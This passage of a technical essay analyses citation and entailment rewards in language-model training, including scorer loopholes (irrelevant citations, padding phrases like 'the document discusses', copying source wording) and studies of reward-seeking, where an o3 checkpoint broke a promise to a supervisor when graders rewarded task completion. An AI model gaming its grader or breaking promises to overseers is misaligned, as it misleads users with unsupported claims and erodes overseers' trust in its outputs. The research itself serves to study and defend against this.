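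The reward depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Zhu and colleagues' prompt counts a claim as fully supported, for a score of 1, if the snippet supports "most information" in it. A sentence that names a drug, its dose, the number of patients in a trial and the outcome could therefore score 1 even if the dose is wrong. Partial support, which scores 0.5, means that the snippet supports more than half of the content, with a small portion missing or contradicted. "Most" and "more than half" mean nearly the same thing, so the judge has little basis for choosing between the two scores. Under strict entailment, a claim should fail if any part of it is missing from the snippet or contradicted by it.

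The same prompt describes fully supported statements as "almost identical" to parts of the snippet, which favours copying over paraphrase. Shao and colleagues mention verbatim copying as a way to maximise citation precision, and rely on a separate part of their reward, which changes during training, to penalise it. The support prompt contains the question, the claim and the snippets but not the rest of the answer, so a sentence such as "He was 25 years old" may reach the judge without the name needed to check it.

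The judge last scores relevance, which Shao and colleagues call precision. It gives the pooled snippets 1 if they are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. In Zhu and colleagues' prompt, the snippets need only support some of the claim's key points. This is a much weaker test than ALCE's precision, which checks whether each citation contributes. In the Germany example, ALCE penalises the citation to the night-life passage. The DR Tulu reward gives full marks because the judge assesses that passage together with the one that names the capital, and the combination is relevant.

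For each claim, the reward then combines the support score r and the relevance score p:

f = 2rp ÷ (r + p), or 0 if both are 0

The relevance verdict makes almost no difference to the reward. If r is 0, then f is 0 whatever p is. If r is 0.5 or 1, the snippets support at least part of the claim, so a consistent judge will also call them relevant, and f is 0.67 for partial support and 1 for full support. Relevance can change the reward only when the judge's two verdicts conflict. The formula therefore mostly measures support rather than balancing recall and precision, and it raises the credit for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67.

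### A worked example

Suppose an answer makes three claims, each with its own citation, and all three identifiers resolve. The snippets fully support two of the claims. The third snippet is relevant to its claim but doesn't support it. The claims score 1, 1 and 0, so F is 2/3 and the reward is

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

The table shows how the reward changes with small changes to this answer.

| Answer | Claim scores | F | V | Reward |
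|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations support all three claims | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third citation is relevant but gives no support | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Third citation gives partial support | 1, 1, 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Third claim needs a citation but has none | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Third citation has an invented identifier | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
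| Third claim deleted | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third claim unsupported, transition sentence added | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| All identifiers resolve, but no citation gives support | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Same three claims with no citations at all | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A misleading citation on the third claim earns the same reward as no citation, but is arguably worse for a reader because it suggests that someone has checked the claim. The last two rows are more worrying, because attaching irrelevant snippets to the same unsupported claims raises the reward from 0 to 0.4.

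How much this matters depends on the other answers in the group, because GRPO scores each answer relative to them. An extra 0.4 for every answer has no effect. But suppose four of eight sampled answers cite nothing and the other four cite snippets that support nothing. The rewards then have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If nothing else separates the answers, those with useless citations receive +1 and the others −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. Once nearly all the answers contain only valid identifiers, this incentive disappears and differences in support determine which answers training reinforces. DR Tulu had learned to cite by imitation before reinforcement learning began, which probably reduced the danger.

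Averaging also gives every claim equal weight, so a report whose citation doesn't support its main conclusion is marked down no more than one with an error in a minor date.

### The citation term in the whole reward

DR Tulu's main reward comes from a judge model that scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. It also has rewards for citations, correct formatting and searching. Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for only about a third of the 4,000-step training run. They turned it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving performance and the judge calls made training much slower. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to the end because citation quality had dropped.

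Citations improved over the whole run. On SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, the imitation-trained model scored 65.3 for citation precision and 51.6 for citation recall. After reinforcement learning, it scored 90.5 and 71.6. This is better evidence than a rise in the training reward would be, because the benchmark used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its precision score measures whether the cited sources support the statement, which is a stricter test than whether they are relevant.

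The citation reward's share of the gain is less clear. Shao and colleagues split one training run at step 650 and continued it for another 650 steps with and without the reward. The average score across four benchmarks was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it, so they credit the rubrics with most of the overall improvement. However, the citation reward had already converged by the split, so the comparison can't show what the reward contributed before then, when citations may have improved fastest.

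Scores from intermediate checkpoints fit that account. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, DR Tulu scored 90.6 for precision and 76.1 for recall after 1,000 steps, and 88.6 and 73.7 after 1,900. So nearly all of the improvement had happened by step 1,000, and both scores fell slightly while the reward was off. Turning the reward back on seems to have helped precision but not recall. The benchmark has only 100 questions, though, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

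Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward doesn't always mean a better model. When they skipped the imitation stage and started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B, the policy reached a higher reward than their usual setup but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suggest that the policy may have learned to satisfy preferences specific to GPT-4.1-mini. This result concerns the combined reward, so it doesn't show that the citation term caused the gap.

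For *DEEPRUBRIC*, the weights are explicit:

R = 0.5 · rubric + 0.2 · format + 0.2 · citation + 0.1 · search

The citation term makes up 0.2 of the reward, and other terms also affect citations. One fifth of the format score depends on whether the answer has any inline citations, which is worth 0.04 of the whole reward. The part of the citation score that covers identifiers, spacing and number of sources is worth up to another 0.08. Citations that look right are therefore worth up to 0.12, the same as the part of the citation score that depends on support. The search term rewards up to six tool calls, whether or not the answer uses the results.

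Zhu and colleagues used no KL penalty, yet their model's citation precision on SQAv2 rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2 during reinforcement learning. The loopholes in the reward didn't prevent a real improvement in how well the citations supported the model's claims, at least over a short run of 140 steps. Neither project's citation scores measure whether the model used the sources it cited.

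### Rewarding the source that a human author cited

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for finding the paper that a human author had cited, instead of asking a judge about support. They gave it passages from computer science papers, with one citation per passage, and masked that citation. The model could take up to five actions, such as searching the Semantic Scholar index or inspecting a paper, and had to choose a paper that one of its searches had returned. The reward was 1 for choosing the cited paper and 0 otherwise. The search results left out the paper containing the passage, so the model couldn't look up the answer in that paper's bibliography.

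Training with GRPO on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 test passages from the following year, averaged over three runs. Most of the gain came from better searching. The cited paper appeared in the search results 68.1% of the time after training, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Accuracy on biomedical papers also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%, without any biomedical training data.

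This reward is much closer to RLVR in mathematics, because each question has a recorded answer. The policy doesn't write the claims, so it can't raise its score by adding easy ones or copying from a snippet. It also can't exploit a judge that accepts "most information".

But the recorded answer is the paper that the author cited, which may not be the only good source and may not even support the claim. Authors also cite papers to give credit or background, and they sometimes cite the wrong paper. A model that finds a better source gets no reward. Choi and colleagues therefore call their measure a proxy and leave it to a separate check to decide whether a source supports the claim. They also kept a passage only if a query built from its own words returned the cited paper among the top 20 results, so the dataset favours sources that share vocabulary with the claim.

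The reward is even weaker evidence that the model used the source to form its claim, because the model starts with a finished claim and looks for a source to match. That order is right for restoring a citation missing from someone else's paper, but in a model that writes its own claims, the same skill would make post-rationalization easier.

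## What optimisation does to an imperfect score

Researchers usually test a scorer on outputs they haven't selected by score. Training then favours the outputs that score highest, which tend to include more of the scorer's mistakes. A scorer can therefore be fairly accurate on a model's answers before training and much less accurate on the model's answers afterwards, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

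### Selecting on a noisy score

Write the score of an output as

U = V + X

where V is its true quality and X is the scorer's error. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed across a model's outputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of an output with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

So half of any gain from selection is error. If we sample 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, that score will average about 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. If the scorer's errors had a variance of 3, only a quarter of the gain would be quality.

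Selection also makes the score less informative about quality. In the first example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all outputs but only about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%, because their scores are close together while their quality still varies a good deal.

Even so, harder selection always improves quality in this model, though by less than the score rises. Training can reduce quality only if the errors behave differently from how the model assumes.

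### Errors with heavy tails

Selecting outputs for high scores can fail to improve their quality if very large scoring errors are too common. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of one exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers selecting only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. It proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then expected quality returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. This happens because an enormous score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from very high quality. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit.

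A KL penalty doesn't fix the problem when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the score's error on the starting model's outputs exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 1/t increases the average error by about 2, however large t is. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.036 for t = 100 and 0.006 for t = 1,000. The policy can therefore get the same extra reward while staying closer to the starting model by concentrating on rarer and larger errors.

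Entailment and citation rewards avoid this extreme because they have a maximum. An entailment probability can't exceed 1, and its logarithm can't exceed 0. Kwa and colleagues also examined two general reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that one of the models scored highly. The best sequence was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

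The reassuring result for light tails depends on errors being independent of quality, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues say doesn't seem to hold in practice. It is also a poor assumption for support scorers. For instance, the 2023 summariser's scorer often accepted names and job titles that weren't in the article, so its errors were concentrated in one kind of unsupported text.

### What a KL penalty does to false passes

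With a bounded reward r, we can work out exactly which policy strikes the best balance between reward and KL divergence. If π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight on the KL term, the optimum is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this expression into the training objective, average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). For any policy π and prompt x, the objective then equals

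β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. The earlier formula for the summariser is the case where r is the log of the entailment probability and β = α/(1 − α).

Now suppose the scorer gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The optimum multiplies the probability of every passing output by exp(1/β) before rescaling. Supported passes and false passes get the same multiplier, so their ratio is unchanged from the starting model.

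For example, suppose that out of 100 answers to a question, 40 have support and pass, 20 lack support and pass, and 40 lack support and fail. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 7.4, and the optimal policy produces about 61 supported passes, 31 false passes and 8 fails per 100 answers. The pass rate has risen by 32 points and support by 21. The scorer used to catch two-thirds of the unsupported answers and now catches about a fifth, although its verdict on any given answer is the same as before. (Across many prompts, the overall ratio can still shift, because prompts with low starting pass rates gain the most passes.)

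A graded score can raise or lower the ratio of supported answers to false passes. Training multiplies the odds of one output against another by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. At β = 0.1, if supported answers score 0.9 and false passes score 0.7, the ratio rises by a factor of 7.4. If false passes instead score 0.95, perhaps because they share more wording with the source, the ratio falls by a factor of 1.65.

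### Checking the prediction on the 2023 summariser

Roit and colleagues published both scorer pass rates and human ratings, so we can check whether their summariser behaved like the pass-or-fail model. Before reinforcement learning, 63.9% of its summaries passed and raters judged 27.3% supported. If every supported summary passed, 27.3 ÷ 63.9, or 43%, of the passing summaries were supported. If training only shifted probability from failing summaries to passing ones, that share would stay the same, and at a pass rate of 94.7%, about 40% of all summaries would be supported. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

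| Model | Scorer pass rate (%) | Predicted support (%) | Human-rated support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9 | (starting point) | 27.3 |
| Filtered data | 74.5 | 31.8 | 31.3 |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 35.5 | 39.0 |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 40.4 | 56.6 |

The prediction is almost exact for the model trained on filtered data. This is encouraging because filtering used only the scorer's pass-or-fail verdicts, though on the reference summaries rather than the model's own. The result for α = 0.2 matches the prediction within the margin of error. At α = 0.1, however, support after optimisation was 16 points higher than the simple model predicted.

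The prediction assumes the most favourable case, that every supported summary passed, so that assumption doesn't explain the gap. If the scorer had rejected 5 of the roughly 27 supported summaries in every hundred, the prediction for α = 0.1 would drop to about 34%.

Chance might explain part of the gap. The published margins treat the three ratings of each summary as independent. If we count each of the 100 summaries per model once, the gap is about two standard errors. The comparison is also imperfect because Roit and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a high-probability summary, for the starting model but sampled summaries from the trained models.

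If the gap is real, the graded reward is one plausible cause. If supported summaries had higher entailment probabilities than false passes, training would favour them, and more strongly at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.2. Or the policy may have learned general habits. A model that learns to leave out details the scorer rejects may also leave out some that the scorer would have accepted. We can't separate these explanations without the scorer's probabilities for the supported summaries and the false passes.

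### When more training makes support worse

Even with a bounded score, the share of supported answers can rise and then fall. Suppose half of a starting model's answers are supported and score 0.8. The other half are unsupported, and nearly all of them score 0.2, but one in every thousand of the model's answers is unsupported and scores 1. The table shows the optimal policy as the KL penalty gets weaker.

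| β | KL divergence | Average score | Supported answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.50 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 76.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 98.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 90.2 |
| 0.02 | 6.66 | 1.00 | 2.2 |

At β = 0.1, training looks like a complete success. With a weaker penalty, the average score keeps rising while the rare error comes to dominate the answers. Testing the scorer on 200 of the starting model's answers would probably have missed the problem, since there is an 82% chance that none would contain the error.

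A simple rule gives the turning point. Let z be any trait of an output, such as 1 if it has support and 0 if it doesn't. Differentiating the average of z under the optimal policy gives

d(average z) ÷ d(1/β) = Cov(z, r)

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs. Support therefore increases only while supported outputs score higher, on average, than the unsupported outputs the policy still produces. Training removes the low-scoring errors first, so the errors that remain can end up scoring higher than the supported answers.

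The same rule applies to traits that nobody meant to reward, such as brevity or copying. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a similar relation for reinforcement learning on language models and identify it as the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models they trained with GRPO.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented a decline of this kind in 2022, in a synthetic setup. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human raters, and they trained proxy reward models on its labels. According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, performance on the true reward starts to fall if the KL divergence grows too large during training. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization. It is hard to say where the decline would start for an entailment score, because that depends on which errors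 the scorer misses and how often the starting model makes them. The 2023 summariser showed no sign of a decline between α = 0.2 and α = 0.1, since human-rated support was still higher at 0.1.

Many GRPO recipes have no KL penalty, so the formula for the optimum doesn't apply to them. What matters then is how quickly each behaviour spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximation for one batch of GRPO training:

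gain in log-weight = c · p · A

where p is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour, A is their average advantage (the normalised reward relative to the group), and c is a constant for the training recipe. Using this advantage together with how common a behaviour was after imitation training gave more accurate predictions of how it would change.

By this formula, a false pass that appears in 20% of answers with an average advantage of 0.5 initially spreads 40 times as fast as one that appears in 0.1% of answers with an average advantage of 2.5. A short run will therefore mostly amplify errors that were already common, while rare ones need longer to become common. This may partly explain why 140 steps of training on the *DEEPRUBRIC* reward improved citations despite the reward's loopholes.

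### Learning what the grader wants

In these models, the policy finds the scorer's errors only by happening to produce them. A capable model could also infer what its grader rewards and write to satisfy it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because, when the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what they intend.

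To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards a certain feature and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

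rate of the feature when the grader wants it − rate when the other authority wants it

and a positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because models otherwise assume that they agree. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law prefers a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and adopted the style.

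Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They began with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed little.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, possibly because all the documents discussed honesty. The gap between the two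 conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find it.

Researchers are also studying what makes traits such as reward-seeking spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, if training is diverse enough.

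Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues studied citation rewards. The closest case from citation training is the DR Tulu run that skipped imitation, in which the policy may have learned its judge's preferences. But a policy can learn those preferences through trial and error without representing the judge, so the run isn't evidence of reward-seeking.

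## Where entailment scorers misjudge support

A scorer's mistakes do more damage in training when they follow a pattern, because the policy can learn the pattern. Researchers have known about some of these patterns since 2018, when they found that simple features of the wording often predicted the correct label in NLI datasets.

### Shortcuts in NLI training data

Crowd workers who write hypotheses for NLI datasets fall into habits that help reveal the label. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the example of the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". To contradict it, a worker wrote that the woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks", and for a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, that she sells them "to help provide for her family". Workers can easily contradict a premise by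 adding "not" or go beyond it by adding a purpose. A simple classifier could therefore predict labels well from the words and word pairs in the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues described the same problem that year, and *HypoNLI* (2020) credits them with the name "hypothesis-only bias".

If a support scorer has this bias, part of the reward depends on wording alone. A policy could gain by avoiding "not" and "never" even where the source reports a negative result, for example by leaving out that a drug did not reduce deaths. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues for contradiction. Its hypothesis-only model was much less confident about entailment (0.58 on average) than about contradiction (0.84), so a policy probably has more to gain from avoiding words linked to contradiction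 than from adding words linked to entailment.

Training data written by language models has the same flaw. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's data worked much better on other models' data than on human-written data. This suggests language models share some patterns in their writing. A scorer trained on synthetic examples might respond to patterns that also appear in the policy's output, though nobody seems to have tested this in a training run.

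Word overlap is another shortcut. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set of cases where shortcuts like this fail. Classifiers trained on MNLI, a large standard NLI dataset, did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time.

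This error would reward a policy that uses the source's words but gets the relations between them wrong, such as which team beat which. Newer scorers still make it. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five scorers, including GPT-4 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and grouped claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the source. In summarisation and long-form question answering, the scorers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when overlap was low. Such a scorer rewards a policy for borrowing the source's wording, which makes its errors harder to catch and its correct claims less likely to be rejected.

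The problem persisted in November 2026. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compared a commercial checking model with a system that combines several models and examines each sentence separately. On long news articles, the errors that only the combined system caught were mostly single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as swapping the two sides in a story or giving a wrong time or quantity.

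### Corrections, harmless edits and empty phrases

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised November 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace tested six scorers for reliance on superficial cues. QuestEval generates questions and compares answers, and SummaC-Conv is the version of SummaC that summarises NLI scores in a histogram. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for this kind of evaluation. ChatGPT-DA prompts GPT-4o-mini to rate consistency directly.

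Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features, such as word overlap, shared names and how much shorter the summary is than the source. They called a summary easy if the network's prediction was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium otherwise. All six scorers distinguished supported from unsupported summaries best in the easy group and substantially worse in the hard group. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply, while UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini declined less on the medium cases.

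In the hard group, surface features point to the wrong answer, so the drop suggests that the scorers rely on similar features. But mislabelled summaries also tend to end up in this group, because the network is counted as wrong when it disagrees with a bad label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and incorrect labels in this kind of benchmark, so label errors may explain part of the drop.

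Comparing versions of the same summary largely avoids that problem. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source, along with versions that people had minimally corrected. They also asked a GPT-4 model for harmless rewrites that paraphrased, simplified or shortened the text, replaced words with synonyms, or added a negation without changing the meaning. A good scorer should raise its score for the correction and barely change it for the rewrites.

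Only GPT-4o-mini responded consistently to corrections, and QuestEval showed no meaningful response. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered the score when a rewrite used negation, for example when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize". This looks like the old association between negation and contradiction, though the experiment can't show the cause. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so the rewriting model may have introduced a few real errors that they missed.

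Another edit left the summary's error in place and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. Every scorer except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini rewarded this edit disproportionately, often as much as a real correction or more. A policy trained on such a score could earn as much reward by padding a faulty summary as by fixing it.

Next, Ramprasad and Wallace looked for text that scores well without making any factual claim. For each scorer, they searched the top-scoring fifth of summaries for word pairs that were unusually common there, and chose the fragment "the document discusses" from the results. They also wrote one stating that the summary follows from the document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much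 as correcting a factual error. The gain was often larger than the difference between summaries by small models and those by much stronger ones such as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed.

Their hand-picked examples hint at how this works. The last column is the plain average of the scores for the claim and the phrase.

| Scorer | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim with phrase | Average of the two |
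|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is just the average of the scores the claim and the phrase would get separately. The phrase raises the combined score without changing how the scorer rates the bad claim. Developers could close this loophole by scoring each claim separately and giving no credit to sentences that assert nothing. That might not be enough for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, whose combined scores are well above the average.

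How much a change in score affects the reward depends on the reward's form. In the MiniCheck example, a logarithmic reward like the one for the 2023 summariser would rise by ln(0.49 ÷ 0.005), or about 4.6. A pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 wouldn't change, because the summary still fails. In the AlignScore example, the phrase would raise even a pass-or-fail reward, because it turns a fail into a pass.

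Nobody designed the scorers for summaries that end in a stray phrase, so one could object that these inputs are out of distribution and the scores on them mean little. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people generally present these scorers as able to compare any summary with any document, so it is unclear what "in distribution" would mean. The objection is even weaker for a training reward, because the policy can move towards whatever text scores well. However, Ramprasad and Wallace edited finished summaries and didn't train a policy. A KL penalty would probably discourage a broken sentence at the end of a summary, but it would do less to stop ordinary sentences that begin "The document discusses", which many models already write.

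### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

GPT-4o-mini did best in these tests, but a prompted judge's background knowledge can affect its verdict on whether a source supports a claim. For example, if a passage names Bonn as the capital of Germany, the judge may rate "Berlin [1]" above the supported answer, "Bonn [1]".

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether a claim's truth affects its support score. They used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs claims from Wikipedia with false variants and includes articles rewritten to agree with the false variants. When GPT-4o-mini judged summaries against a factual article, it scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. When it judged them against a rewritten article, so that the unsupported summary was the true one, the rate rose to 3.1%. The average difference between the two scores also shrank significantly.

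An error rate of 3.1% is low, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. But ranking two summaries is an easy test, since a judge can rank them correctly and still give both a passing score.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects in a related task, where judges compare answers with a reference answer instead of a document. They replaced the references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is about chance. The drop was especially large for answers that matched the new reference, because the judges often rejected them. It almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's prior knowledge, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions when there was no such conflict.

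Some of the random swaps were absurd, such as naming someone with no connection to football as the best goalkeeper. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o did better on the science questions, at 77.1%. Larger models weren't consistently more reliable, but reasoning before answering seemed to help. On the random swaps, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

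This bias could distort the training reward in two ways. A judge might accept a true statement that isn't in the source, much as the 2023 summariser's scorer passed unsupported names and job titles. It might also reject an accurate report of a source that is surprising or out of date. If both happen, a policy that ignores the passage and answers from memory can get a higher reward than one that follows the passage closely.

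Other recent evidence is more reassuring. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), judges rated text generated from factual and counterfactual inputs on a five-point scale. The Kimi judge rated faithfulness only 0.049 points lower for counterfactual inputs, and a DeepSeek judge 0.177 points lower. Neither judge penalised sentences it considered counterfactual any more than human annotators did. These results and GPT-5's suggest that the problem is much smaller in strong recent judges. But developers often train with cheaper judges, such as GPT-4.1-mini for DR Tulu, and should test those separately.

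### How accurate current scorers are

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* is the main public comparison of scorers. It combines 11 datasets of documents, claims and human labels of whether the documents support the claims. It ranks scorers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. In early 2025, Godbole and Jia measured 77.4% for the best small checker on the development data. Hobbs and Hinson reported that, as of mid-November 2026, the five best published systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5% on the test data. Their own commercial system also scored 79.5%. All the leading systems scored close to 60% on one dataset, ExpertQA. Unreliable labels may be lowering the scores. The test labels are also public, so some models may have seen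 them in training.

The average also does not show how many unsupported claims a scorer accepts. Hobbs and Hinson's system includes two commercial models that return a probability instead of text. Used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and about a third of unsupported ones.

Suppose 80% of a policy's claims are supported before it trains on a pass-or-fail reward from one of these scorers. About 92% of the claims that pass would be supported. If training only removes failing claims, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example, the share of supported claims rises only to about 92%, while the pass rate reaches 100%.

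General-purpose frontier models are stricter. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 claims from the same benchmark to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a probability. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same (73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev), but Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23.2%. These acceptance rates pool all the claims, so they aren't comparable with the one-third above, which averages over datasets. Astra's strictness also led it to reject about 27% of the supported claims. More reasoning effort made almost no difference, although the prompt told the model not to write out its reasoning.

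Adding a second judge may help less than expected. Both models were wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. Jev also accepted 24 of the 28 unsupported claims that Astra accepted. Wrong human labels could explain some of this overlap, because two judges that correctly disagree with a wrong label would both be counted as mistaken.

A judge's prompt can matter as much as its model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* tested judges on 320 long answers about documents. People had marked 68 of these answers as ungrounded because they contained at least one unsupported claim. The counts below are calculated from the paper's published precision and recall.

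| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded answers accepted (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | original | 48 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | original | 49 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | revised | 22 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | revised | 35 | 42 |

With the original prompt, GPT-5 accepted about as many ungrounded answers as GPT-4o. A slightly modified prompt cut that number by more than half, but GPT-5 then rejected almost four times as many grounded answers. Its overall accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, while a judge that called every answer grounded would get 79%. The new prompt mostly changed how strict GPT-5 was, not how well it could tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones.

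Which error is worse depends on what the policy learns from it. False passes train it to treat certain unsupported claims as safe, while an overly strict judge trains it to avoid fair paraphrases and reasonable inferences. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents review 30 errors on claims from Wikipedia and found that most of their system's own mistakes came from being too strict, such as rejecting a claim over a trivial missing detail.

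Automatic judges also make errors when checking whether citations support claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers marked a claim as fully supported only if the cited sources supported every part of it. An automatic judge agreed with them on 69% of claims, and in 85% of the disagreements it accepted a claim they had rejected. Agreement rose to 75% after they excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) used a deliberately difficult test in which only 18.4% of citations supported their claims. Eight judges achieved F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences were too small to rank them.

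Judges do better when the evidence is short. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to compare medical claims with verbatim quotes. The model agreed with one annotator on 91% of 70 pairs and with the other on 89%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Whenever it disagreed with an annotator, the model was stricter.

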